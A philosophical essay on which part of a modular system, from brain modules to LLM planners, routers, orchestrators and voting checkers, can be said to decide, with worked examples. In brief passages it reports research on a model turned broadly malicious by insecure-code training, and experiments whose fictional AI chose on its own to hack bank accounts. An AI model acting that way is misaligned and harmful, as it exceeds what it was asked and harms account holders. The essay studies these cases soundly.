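The American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea of mental faculties in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but by faculties he meant mechanisms, not abilities. Each of his modules deals with one kind of information, such as speech or visible shapes. Modules work quickly and automatically, which is why people who know English can't hear a clearly spoken English sentence as mere noise. A mechanism can be a module even if nobody can remove it or run it by itself, although brain damage can impair one module and leave others intact.

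Fodor thought the most important feature of modules was that they use only a small part of what a person knows. His best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails. Somebody who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer. On Fodor's account, the visual system can't use what she learned from the ruler.

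Since modules are mechanisms, Locke's objection that powers do not act doesn't apply to them, but two of his other complaints sometimes do:

- He said that faculties explain nothing. This applies to a module if we know only the name of its job. "The speech module understands speech" is no better than his example of the digestive faculty. But Fodor's claim about the illusion does tell us something, because it predicts which knowledge will fail to help.
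- He said that people imagine faculties as separate agents that give and obey orders. This applies to anyone who writes that one module persuades another, unless they can restate it as a claim about what signals pass between them.

Fodor thought that people form beliefs and make plans with what he called central systems, not with a module for choosing, because almost anything they know may turn out to be relevant. The woman's refusal might depend on her father's bad knee, the price of train tickets or something her sister said at Christmas. Fodor was pessimistic about explaining such processes, and thought that the more a process draws on everything a person knows, the less anybody understands it. So the case for dividing the work among simpler parts is strongest for abilities such as seeing shapes, and weaker for a decision about where to live. However, there are good models of much simpler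 choices.

### A choice between a face and a house

Figdor describes a kind of experiment in which a participant looks at an unclear picture and presses one key if she thinks it shows a face and another if she thinks it shows a house. Suppose the picture shows a face. In the drift-diffusion model, the running total *x* starts at 0, and the participant presses "face" if *x* reaches +1 and "house" if it reaches −1. The evidence raises *x* by 0.5 per second, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 over one second.

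In the first tenth of a second, the push adds only 0.05, while the noise typically moves the total up or down by about 0.3. The noise can therefore take the total to −1 even though the picture shows a face.

To calculate how often this happens, we can use the quantity e^(−*x*). The upward push tends to make this quantity smaller. The noise tends to make it larger, because a fall in *x* increases it by more than an equal rise reduces it. With these numbers the two effects cancel, so its average never changes. It starts at e^0, which is 1, so its average must also be 1 when the process ends. If *p* is the probability that the total reaches +1 first, then:

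*p* × e^(−1) + (1 − *p*) × e^1 = 1

It follows that *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the participant will press "face" about 73 times in 100 and "house" about 27 times. A different push or different bounds would change these proportions.

| Case | Push per second | Bounds | Correct answers | Average time to reach a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.5 | ±1 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| Clearer picture | 1 | ±1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
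| Same picture, more cautious participant | 0.5 | ±2 | 88% | 3.05 seconds |

Unlike extra caution, the clearer picture makes the participant faster as well as more accurate. We can now look for the component that chose.

| Component | What it does | Something else that does much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Pushes the total towards +1 | A current carrying a boat |
| Noise | Moves the total at random | Gusts of wind shaking a leaf |
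| Running total | Keeps the sum of these changes | A gauge collecting rain |
| Bounds | Fix where the process ends | The height of a bath's overflow |
| Trigger | Starts a key press when the total reaches a bound | A float closing a valve in a cistern |

The participant, not any component of the model, chose which key to press, and the model describes part of how she did it. The trigger is the easiest component to mistake for the chooser, because it acts last and the key press depends on it, but it would respond in the same way to a total of +1 if the evidence concerned the weather. The noise can make the difference between pressing "face" and pressing "house" without choosing either, just as a gust of wind can change where a golf ball lands without choosing where.

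A part can use the running total without reading it, as the float in a cistern uses the water level. This answers the objection that the total is evidence about a face only if something reads it that way. Balderas Rosas quotes Dennett's own remark that every system of representations needs "at least one user", but the user can be a part of this kind. Adding an inner judge who looks at the total would not help. If he always answered "face" at +1, he would only do what the trigger already does. If he sometimes overruled the total, we would have to explain how he decided when to.

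The model doesn't explain what moves the bounds apart when the psychologist tells the participant to be careful. A theory that added an executive to decide how careful to be would bring back the homunculus with fewer duties. A better theory would include a mechanism that widens the bounds after a mistake and narrows them after a series of correct answers, though that still would not explain how the participant understands the word "careful". The model also doesn't explain where the options come from. The psychologist supplied the face and the house, but the woman with the job offer could have thought of a new option, such as asking to work from home.

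### What makes the whole an agent

As with the fruit flies, a good fit with the model does not show that anything is choosing. Nobody thinks that a grain of pollen chooses, but in a tank of the right size with a gentle upward current, it would also reach the top before the bottom 73 per cent of the time.

Dennett suggests a difference between living things and machines that may matter here. A computer's circuits get power whether or not they do their jobs well, so nothing in the computer "has to care", whereas neurons can starve. An animal can also do well or badly, and a choice about where to feed may save its life. But having something at stake is not enough for the kind of choice the woman made, since by Dennett's account neurons compete for their lives too, and so do bacteria.

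Another difference is what the whole can do with its choice. The participant, unlike the grain of pollen, can say that she thought she saw a nose, correct herself when the next picture is clearer, or decide that the experiment is boring and go home. These are among the things we explain by her reasons, at what Hornsby would call the personal level. But each of these abilities presumably depends on further mechanisms, and we can't tell from a list of mechanisms how many are needed, or how they must work together, for there to be an agent.

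Dennett's method cannot answer this by itself, because his programmer starts with a task described in human terms, such as understanding a question, and looks for simpler parts that could perform it. That is a reasonable way to start with the woman, since we already know that she chooses. Someone who starts with the parts and wants to know whether they make up something that chooses has to look at what the whole does and whether reasons affect what it does.

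## Which thing decides in an artificial system built from modules

The engineer who reads the online shop's logs can see that the planner produced the line "refund £40", that a second program compared the amount with a limit, and that a third sent an instruction to the bank. Locke's objection to the claim that the will chooses does not apply to the planner, because the planner is a removable part and not a power. Whether the planner decides anything depends on what deciding requires and whether something else in the system meets those requirements better.

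Identifying what decides is harder here than it was with the woman, because the shop contains several overlapping wholes and engineers disagree about which one is the agent.

### What engineers call the agent

Planners of this kind now usually contain a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, which engineers set by training the model on large amounts of text. By repeating the calculation, the model can produce an answer, a plan or an instruction.

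Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, insists that the language model is only a component of an agent and is, on its own, "a brain without hands". When people say that a model uses a tool, the model has produced a description of an action, and separate software then carries it out and handles the result. Vishnyakova reserves the word "agent" for the larger system, which includes a control program, tools, a memory and rules about what the system may do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly define AI agents as compound software systems that include one or more models.

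Other engineers also call the whole system the agent but say that one part of it decides. In *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education* (2026), Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues describe a typical agent as having a perception module, a memory, a reasoning module that "makes decisions about the best actions to take", and an action module that carries them out. When several such systems work together, engineers call each one an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) says that language models have made it even harder to agree on a definition. The names of the parts are not settled either. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan noted that people had begun to use "large language model" both for the model and for the systems built around it.

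Vishnyakova's main reason for separating the agent from the model is that "the model can be swapped out, the agent persists". This shows that the two are different, but it doesn't show which of them decides. A restaurant can survive its chef's departure even if the chef decided everything on the menu. If the shop replaced its planner and half the refunds changed, that would be some reason to think the old planner had been making the decisions.

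### The candidates

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates philosophers have proposed for the mind in a language model, if there is one. The table applies these candidates to the shop and adds two larger systems.

| Candidate | In the shop | An obvious difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | The numbers on a disk | They do nothing until a computer uses them |
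| Physical instance | One machine running the model | It may serve many customers at once |
| Virtual instance | The model's processing of one conversation, on whatever machines | It ends if a different model takes over |
| Thread | All the processing that continues one conversation, even by different models | The models may work very differently |
| Character | "Sam", the friendly helper the customer talks to | It may be only a role |
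| Model with its scaffold | The model plus its memory, tools and rules | Some of this may have nothing to do with deciding |
| Team of models | The planner, a fraud checker and a stock checker | It may be no more than a collection |

The weights are the easiest to rule out. They are a vehicle of the model's abilities, as alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate, and a stored copy of them does not issue refunds. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers also argues that a model, considered apart from any use of it, does not change during a conversation, and that its behavior varies too much between conversations for any single set of beliefs and desires to fit it.

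The physical machine is not a much better candidate, since a machine in one city may process a customer's complaint and a machine in another may process her next message. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that if an AI system had free will, it would be a property of the system "in its entirety" and not of the computer. He compares this with saying that a human being has free will and her brain does not. This is a good reason to look at the software instead of the chips, but it doesn't help us choose between the planner and the assistant, since both are software.

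### The Chinese Room

Philosophers had an earlier dispute about parts and wholes in computers. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and the rule book tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the characters he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer running a program also only matches symbols by their shapes, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

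Critics answered with an argument known as the systems reply. They said Searle is only one part of the system, doing the job of a computer's processor. He may not understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rule book and the boxes, does. If they are right, Searle committed the converse of the mereological fallacy by denying something of the whole because it was not true of a part.

Searle found it hard to believe that a man who understands no Chinese could become part of something that does just by being given some bits of paper. He also imagined the man memorising the rule book, doing all the matching in his head and working outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese. Since the system is only a part of him, Searle thought it could not understand Chinese either.

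The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that this last step depends on the principle that if a person does not do something, no part of the person does it. The principle is false for many verbs. For example, a woman's heart beats seventy times a minute, though the woman herself does not. The principle may be true of understanding, but Searle would have to show this, and there is some evidence against it. If we ask the man in English where he grew up, he may say Denver, and if we ask in Chinese, the answer may be Shanghai. He cannot explain the Chinese answer, and no Chinese question will get him to mention Denver. This looks like the separation that experimenters looked for in split-brain patients.

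Searle was right, however, that the systems reply does not show that the system understands. It shows only that we cannot settle the matter by looking at the man. Similarly, the engineer in the shop cannot tell whether the planner or the assistant knows what a lamp is from the fact that no chip does. She has to examine each of them separately.

### Conditions for deciding

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. It must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. His own example is going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. In his paper on free will, List adds that the agent must have alternatives and that its mental states must control what it does. They have control if two things are true of the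 refund:

1. If the system had not intended to give a refund, there would have been no refund.
2. If it had the same intention in other similar circumstances, there would be a refund then too.

List argues that a computer may have alternatives even though its electrical state at one moment fixes its state at the next. We can also describe the system by its information and goals, he says, and this coarser description may leave several actions open. He thinks the coarser description is the one that matters for choice. Steward would disagree, since she requires more than one outcome to be possible with the whole past held fixed.

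Engineers often set looser conditions for agency. Feng and colleagues require an agent to be able to form an intention and carry it out, but they count any impetus for action as an intention. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires that a system be able to represent how its actions relate to their outcomes, and acknowledges that people in AI usually demand less of an agent than people who study human behaviour do. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both what a model represents internally and how it is disposed to act. Considering both is sensible, since a program could produce the words "I have decided" without representing any alternatives.

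Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that if we can credit a thing with any goal we like, everything is an agent. For example, a paperweight is perfectly rational if all outcomes are equally good for it. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if it would also behave differently in some different circumstances. We could also require that it try another way to reach the same goal when its usual one fails.

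| Condition | What to check in the shop | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | If the bank rejects the refund, does it find another way to settle the complaint? | List, Jørgensen and colleagues |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Does the choice change when a relevant fact changes, and stay the same when only the wording does? | Hacker, for people |
| Control | Would the customer have got no refund if it had intended something else? | List |
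| Unity over time | Does what it settled on Monday guide what it does on Friday? | Chalmers, for what we talk to |

Consciousness is not one of these conditions. Some philosophers think nothing can choose without it, and they would have to add it to the list.

### A network with internal experts

In an ordinary language model, each word or piece of a word passes through a long series of layers. Each layer has an attention stage, which brings in information from earlier words, and then a processing stage. In a mixture-of-experts model, each processing stage has several versions, called experts, and a small router selects which to use.

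In one common design, the router gives each expert a score and keeps the two highest. Suppose that the scores for one word are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The router keeps the experts with scores of 2 and 1, and gives the one with the higher score this share:

e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) ≈ 0.73

The other expert gets the remaining 0.27. The layer then multiplies each expert's output by its share, adds the results and passes on the sum.

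The router selects experts anew for every word at every layer, so "broken" and "lamp" in a customer's complaint may go to different experts. The complaint does not go to a specialist in lamps or refunds who settles it, as the name "expert" suggests. Each expert outputs a list of numbers that contributes only to the next step of a shared calculation. Beckmann and Butlin note that the attention stages are the same for all words and that every expert reads from and adds to the same stream of information. An expert is therefore not given a complaint to settle and has no goal concerning the customer. The router picks experts only in the way that the trigger in the drift-diffusion model starts a key press. If anything in this design decides to give a refund, it is the whole network as it runs.

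The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks even this goes too far if we mean something that lasts for a whole conversation. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". A data centre in Vancouver may handle one step, another in Virginia the next, and a third in Texas the one after that, with different experts involved each time. Birch holds that only the written record connects these steps. He allows that a step could contain momentary mental states, but regards a helper that lasts through the conversation as an illusion.

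In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues instead that we talk to a virtual thing that belongs to the thread of a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Many machines around the world may store and update the cart, but it is still a single cart, and a customer who adds a lamp can rely on finding it there. The example shows that something can last even if it moves between machines. But a shopping cart is little more than a list, and a list can last without deciding anything. Chalmers needs the conversation to preserve something more like a plan.

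Beckmann and Butlin think that it does. While a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier word and draws on them when it produces the next one. They calculate that Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, has this many links to earlier words when it produces the word after the first hundred:

8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links

The number of links shows only that a lot of information passes along them, as it does in a telephone exchange. An experiment with rhymes is better evidence. Researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the second line, and then steered the line towards that word. If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those two words but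 not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance over Chalmers's thread. When the same model continues on another machine, it usually reprocesses the conversation and reaches almost the same internal state, whereas a different model reaches a different one. Birch is right that often only the written record travels between machines, but this matters less when the same model can rebuild its plan from that record. A decision about a lamp may take a few hundred words, so something that lasts for one conversation lasts long enough to make it.

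### The character the customer meets

The customer thinks of herself as talking to Sam, who is cheerful and apologises often, rather than to a virtual instance. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that we think of such a system as playing a character. We can then use ordinary psychological words without supposing that the model has all the human features that go with them. But if Sam is only a role, it seems Sam can't decide anything.

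Keeling and Street argue that characters are real, using Dennett's idea that beliefs and desires are real wherever describing them lets us predict behaviour efficiently. They compare a conversation with a game of Dungeons and Dragons, in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. We could predict much of the game from what the Queen wants, but there are only two minds at the table, because the players' own intentions explain the game more simply and reliably. By contrast, they argue that no description of a language model's machinery predicts a conversation with it nearly as well as the character's beliefs and desires do, and that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, not inside the model.

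This view lets Sam survive a change of model, but makes it harder to credit Sam with the refund. If the Queen banishes the Bard, Roberta made that decision. To show that Sam decides, one would have to show that nothing is related to Sam as Roberta is to the Queen, and the running model is an obvious candidate for that role. If Sam exists partly in what the customer says and expects, then the customer also helps form the thing that decides on her own complaint.

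Evidence also suggests that some characters have a basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which a model trained to write insecure code then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers traced this to a pattern of internal activity that works rather like a personality trait. Strengthening the pattern made a model behave badly across many subjects, and weakening it reduced the bad behavior.

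A trait can explain a decision without making it. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a character stable enough to recognise again, and they understand a persona as a "dispositional profile", or set of behavioural tendencies. But a tendency is a kind of power. If Sam is a profile, then Locke's argument applies after all, and saying "Sam decided" is like saying that the woman's stubbornness decided. One of the two new views they propose avoids this problem by identifying the mind with the virtual instance while it has a certain persona. On this view, a running process that behaves in Sam's way makes the decision.

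### A planner and the code that obeys it

The shop's assistant has a common design in which a language model plans and ordinary code carries out the plan. A customer reports that her lamp arrived broken. The planner's text compares a refund with a replacement, notes that the lamp is out of stock, and ends with an instruction to refund £40. The code then sends her the money.

Bennett and Hacker's argument about brains does not apply to this planner. The planner produces a comparison and a choice, and if the customer adds that her sister has mended the lamp, it may produce a different choice and a reason for it. Bennett and Hacker could still say that producing text is too small a part of what people do when they decide. They could also ask whether the stated reason affected the choice, since a planner might produce a convincing reason for a refund it would have given anyway. One can test this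 by changing the fact mentioned in the reason and seeing whether the refund changes too.

The planner's inability to carry out its own plans does not matter much. A judge who imposes a fine does not collect the money, and the woman decided to refuse the job before she told anyone. What the planner controls and what information it has matter more. Four small changes to the case show how much the planner can differ from the whole assistant.

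| Change to the case | What the planner produces | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refund £40 | Refunds £40 |
| The lamp cost £80, and the code turns refunds over £50 into vouchers | Refund £80 | Sends a voucher |
| The customer writes that she has mended the lamp, but the memory software drops the message | Refund £40 | Refunds £40 |
| On Monday the assistant promises a refund on Friday, and the memory software saves the promise | On Friday, refund £40 | Keeps the promise |
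| The memory software loses the promise | On Friday, asks what is wrong | Breaks the promise |

The planner does not always control the result. In the voucher case, it picked a refund, but the rule in the code, which somebody at the shop must have written, changed the refund to a voucher. When the memory software drops a message, the planner responds properly to the facts it has, but the assistant as a whole fails to respond to something the customer told it. Vishnyakova makes a similar point about longer tasks, in which a model may go through dozens of steps and at each one has only the information that the surrounding software gives it.

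The promise is the best reason for treating the larger system as the agent, because on Friday the planner starts with nothing from Monday except what the memory software supplies. If anything has a plan that lasts the week, it is the planner together with its memory. So which thing decides may depend on the decision. The running planner is the best candidate for having picked the refund on Monday morning, but only the whole assistant can be said to have kept the promise.

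"The planner picked a refund" and "the assistant refunded the customer" can then both be true, because picking and refunding are different acts. In the case of the woman's brain, by contrast, the rival claims were about the same decision. The engineer can also run the planner alone on a test machine, where it will compare refunds with replacements for invented customers. An eye cannot see on its own, which makes it less convincing to reply that the assistant picks with its planner as a woman sees with her eyes.

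### A model that directs other models

In a third design, one program directs several models. Engineers call this program an orchestrator, whether it is ordinary code or a language model. Ordinary code might run a fraud check, then a stock check, and then issue a refund if both succeed. It follows a fixed order without weighing any considerations. Vishnyakova describes factories where the orchestrator is a large language model that plans the work and assigns tasks, such as inspecting steel or watching for faults, to small models beside the machines. This kind of orchestrator can order a second inspection or ignore a report that doesn't fit the others.

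A part of a modular system can make decisions without competing with the whole. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, and so becomes that agent's user. The specialised agent may decide what a symptom most likely means, while the chatbot decides what to tell the patient. An editor and her reviewers divide decisions about a book similarly. If the reviewers' reports are good, she may follow them every time, but she could still have asked for another report.

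In some systems, though, the whole seems to have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss a common type of learning program made of two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses whichever action the critic predicts will bring the largest reward. The critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards received. Suppose such a program picks routes for a courier, and the reward is the courier's tips. The critic predicts £5 for the river route and £3 for the hill route, so the actor picks the river. Roadworks then cut tips on the river route to £2. The critic lowers its prediction for that route, and the actor switches to the hill.

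| | What it works towards |
|---|---|
| Actor | The highest predicted tip |
| Critic | The smallest error in its predictions |
| The two together | The highest actual tip |

The actor would follow a prediction even if it was far too high, and the critic would be just as successful if tips were low and it predicted them correctly. Only the pair works towards the tips themselves. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that we may treat the pair as one agent because a simple model with a single decision-maker correctly represents what the more complicated model with two would do. This depends on the critic continuing to learn. If it stopped, the actor would go on picking the river route after the roadworks began, and we could no longer explain its choices by saying that the program was pursuing tips.

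The courier example refutes the idea that a whole can have only the goals it gets from one of its parts. It also shows that connecting the parts in the right way matters more than how clever each part is. But Jørgensen and colleagues do not say that behaving like the courier is all there is to being an agent, and the courier's program gives little reason to think that it deliberates.

### Three checkers and one payment

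Teams of language models often have no director. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most of them combine their answers through a majority vote, a judge or a consensus. Majority voting leads to a puzzle that is central to Christian List and Philip Pettit's theory of group agents, such as courts and companies.

Suppose the shop uses three checkers to approve payments to its suppliers. A payment should go out only if it is within budget and somebody has authorised it.

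| | Within the budget? | Authorised? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker B | Yes | No | No |
| Checker C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each checker's answers are consistent, most checkers find that the payment meets the first condition, most find that it meets the second, and most conclude that the shop should not pay. The shop therefore needs a rule for turning their votes into a decision. If the checkers vote on the two conditions and the software works out the result, the shop pays. If they vote only on whether to pay, it does not. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. No rule can guarantee that a group's opinions on connected questions will be complete and consistent if the rule treats members equally, handles every question the same way, and accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member.

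If the shop votes on the conditions, it pays although only A would have paid. With a third condition, that the goods have arrived, the shop can pay although all three checkers would have refused. This happens if A doubts only the arrival, B doubts only the authorisation, and C doubts only the budget, because two of the three then affirm each condition. List mentions this possibility when he argues that a group can have attitudes that no member shares. He also argues that contributing to a group agent's action does not make the action the member's own.

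The payment is certainly not B's decision or C's, and in the second case it isn't A's either. One might say that it belongs to the engineer who chose the rule, and she did have something to choose between. Suppose that there are two conditions again, and that each checker judges each of them correctly four times out of five, independently of the others. The probability that a majority judges a condition correctly is:

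0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the checkers vote on each condition separately, a payment that meets both will go out with probability 0.896 × 0.896, or about 0.80. If they vote on whether to pay, each will approve it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a majority will approve it with probability about 0.70.

| | Vote on the conditions | Vote on payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment meets both conditions | Goes out 80% of the time | Goes out 70% of the time |
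| Payment meets only one | Goes out 9% of the time | Goes out 7% of the time |

An engineer who wants suppliers to be paid will prefer to have the checkers vote on the conditions, and she will accept a few more wrong payments. If all three checkers use the same language model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which will change the figures. The engineer has decided how to handle payments in general, but she has not decided to make this particular payment, which she may never hear about.

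List would consider whether the team itself is an agent. He regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics, so he has no reason to treat a group of programs differently. But the voting puzzle is not enough to show that this team decides. An electrician could wire three pairs of heat and damp sensors to a fan so that it starts when most of the heat sensors and most of the damp sensors are triggered. The fan would sometimes start when only one pair had detected both, but nobody would say it had made a decision. The puzzle shows that none of the checkers decided to pay, but it leaves open whether anything else did.

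List's own standard is that we should believe in a group agent only if we need it to explain what the group does. Here the votes and the rule explain everything. We would have more reason to believe in a group agent if the team noticed that its answers conflicted, sent for the invoice and voted again, or if it refused a payment this week because it had refused a similar one last week. Courts do things like this as courts, even after all the original judges have retired.

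Larger teams can also behave in ways that their members do not. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction among language models can strengthen the models' biases, create new ones or overturn their individual preferences, and that these effects depend on group size in unexpected ways. According to a summary of the work by NERDS, a research group in Copenhagen, groups built from the same model and given the same task can reach opposite outcomes only because they differ in size. An engineer who had tested one model by itself could not have predicted this. But such effects don't by themselves show that the group makes a decision, since a crowd leaving a stadium can also get stuck when none of its members wants to stay.

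### The view that nothing in the system decides

Sceptics think that none of these candidates decides anything, and they give different reasons.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. If so, "refund £40" is no more an instruction than a pattern the tide leaves in the sand. The bank still moves the money, because people have arranged for it to respond to such patterns. The argument depends on what counts as the right kind of intention. The model that planned its rhyme had a state that preceded the words and steered them towards a particular ending, so a sceptic has to explain what else an intention needs.

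Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework*, distinguish systems merely inspired by agency, including those built on language models, from fully autonomous systems, which produce and maintain themselves. They say that only living things are fully autonomous at present. This fits Steward's view that agency belongs to animals. But this standard would exclude an AI assistant however well it responded to reasons, so we would need to know why a system must make its own cells to be able to decide.

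*Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) raises an objection that is easier to test. A language model receives everything as text, including a report of a broken lamp, so ambiguous or hostile wording can change what it takes the situation to be. The engineer could check how serious this is by rewriting a hundred complaints without changing the facts. If the planner's choices changed with the wording, it would be responding to something other than the reasons. Wording can sway people too, so what matters is how often it happens.

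If running a program never amounts to understanding, as Searle argues, then none of the candidates (the planner, the assistant or the team) understands what a refund is. But the man in his Chinese room isn't enough to establish this, because the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it.

Chalmers says that the language models we talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether the agency, beliefs and desires are real. We can still ask which part of the system has the quasi-desire to settle the complaint. Beckmann and Butlin make the same point about people who think that talk of a model's mind is only a useful fiction, since they still have to specify who the characters in that fiction are.

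If the sceptics are right, only people decide, and it is hard to find a person who decided on this refund. The shop's managers decided that refunds under £50 could go out without anyone reading the complaint. The engineer decided which planner to install. The customer decided to complain. None of them decided that this customer should have £40, so perhaps nobody did, just as nobody decides which ticket wins a lottery, although people decide to hold it and honour the result.

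## Assigning credit and blame to components of AI systems

Suppose a customer's lamp arrives broken, and the shop's memory software drops the message in which she sent a photograph of the damage. The planner has no evidence of the damage and picks "no refund". It would have picked a refund if it had received the photograph, so the memory software's error caused the refusal. If any component decided to refuse, it was the planner. But neither program can pay the customer £40 or apologise to her, so the shop is accountable for the refusal.

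People ask about all three with the same questions, such as "What was responsible?" An engineer who asks this usually wants to know what to repair, and the customer's lawyer wants to know whom to sue. Neither needs to know what made the decision, and an answer that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

### How people divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read a story in which a powerful AI hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a request from a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

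When Brown told the AI to hack the bank, participants rated him as more of a cause than the AI (82 versus 62). When he only asked it to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack the bank, they rated the AI higher (80 versus 51). Participants were harsher on people than on software. When the roles were swapped, a person who chose to hack the bank after an AI asked for money scored 93, compared with the AI's 80. Another version added a developer who had not tested the AI properly. The developer scored 82 and Brown's rating fell to 38, although in this version Brown had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

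In the fifth study, 160 participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which obtained the passwords and moved the money. Half read that Brown had ordered the hacking, and half that he had only asked for money.

| | Cause, if Brown ordered hacking | Blame | Cause, if he only asked for money | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
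| Brown | 89 | 93 | 25 | 28 |
| Language model | 52 | 48 | 69 | 70 |
| Agentic tool | 57 | 50 | 78 | 79 |

When Brown had only asked for money, participants rated the tool significantly higher than the language model on both cause and blame. When he had ordered the hacking, the differences between the two components could have been due to chance.

Carro and Lagnado also compared these ratings with those of 56 people in an earlier study who had read about an undivided AI that thought of the hacking itself. They report that dividing the AI lowered its causal rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating of the language model alone, and the average for the two components is about 74, so the real drop was smaller. Brown's rating fell much further, from 51 to 25. However, the earlier participants, unlike the later ones, had also read that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. In the first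 study, 50 people who read about an undivided AI and no campaign gave Brown 42, so the campaign may explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

Brown did the same thing in every version, so if jurors think this way, a defence lawyer could make a user look less responsible just by describing the software in more detail.

The results are less informative about deciding. Nobody asked the participants which component decided, and all those who read about the vague request had already read that the AI "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the bank. In the divided version, the language model directed the tool to hack the accounts, so the model seems more likely to have decided, yet participants blamed the tool more. Perhaps they thought the tool could have refused, or perhaps their ratings of cause and blame depend more on which component was closest to the harm than on which one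 decided.

A further experiment could ask participants directly about deciding, and vary whether the tool in the story could refuse. The answers would be good evidence of how people use the word "decide", but they would not show whether a real component meets the conditions for deciding, because participants would know only what the story told them about the tool.

### Dividing the credit by arithmetic

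Engineers often want to know how much each component contributes to a system's success. One method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players wins together. It imagines the components joining the system one at a time, and gives each component its average contribution over every possible order:

share = average of (score after the component joins − score before it joins)

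Suppose a planner working alone settles half of all complaints correctly, so it scores 0.5. A critic, which finds mistakes well but plans poorly, scores 0.1 alone. Together they score 0.9, and with neither of them the system scores 0.

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Critic adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, then critic | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Critic, then planner | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.25 |

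The two shares add up to 0.9, the score of the whole system. Together, the planner and the critic score 0.3 more than the sum of their separate scores, and the method splits this bonus equally between them. Leave-one-out, which takes less computation, removes each component from the full system in turn and measures the loss. It gives the planner 0.8 and the critic 0.4, which add up to more than 0.9 because each figure includes the whole bonus.

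It is tempting to read the planner's 0.65 as its share of the decisions. To see why this is wrong, count the power supply as a third component, without which the system scores 0. There are now six possible orders. The power supply adds 0.9 in the two orders where it joins last, 0.5 when it joins after only the planner, 0.1 when it joins after only the critic, and nothing in the two orders where it joins first. Its share is therefore:

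(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0.40

The planner's share falls to 0.35 and the critic's to 0.15. The power supply now has the largest share, though it chose nothing. The planner loses almost half its share even though its behavior hasn't changed.

The arithmetic is correct, because the system does depend on its power supply. But a component's share of the result measures how much the score depends on it, and a score can depend heavily on components that choose nothing. A component that does choose may also get no credit. If a planner made so many bad choices that the system did better without it, its share could be negative even though it made those choices.

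### What the shares depend on

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models and calls each model an agent. It finds that an agent's importance depends on what change the analyst makes to the agent, how they weight the different combinations of agents, and what result they measure.

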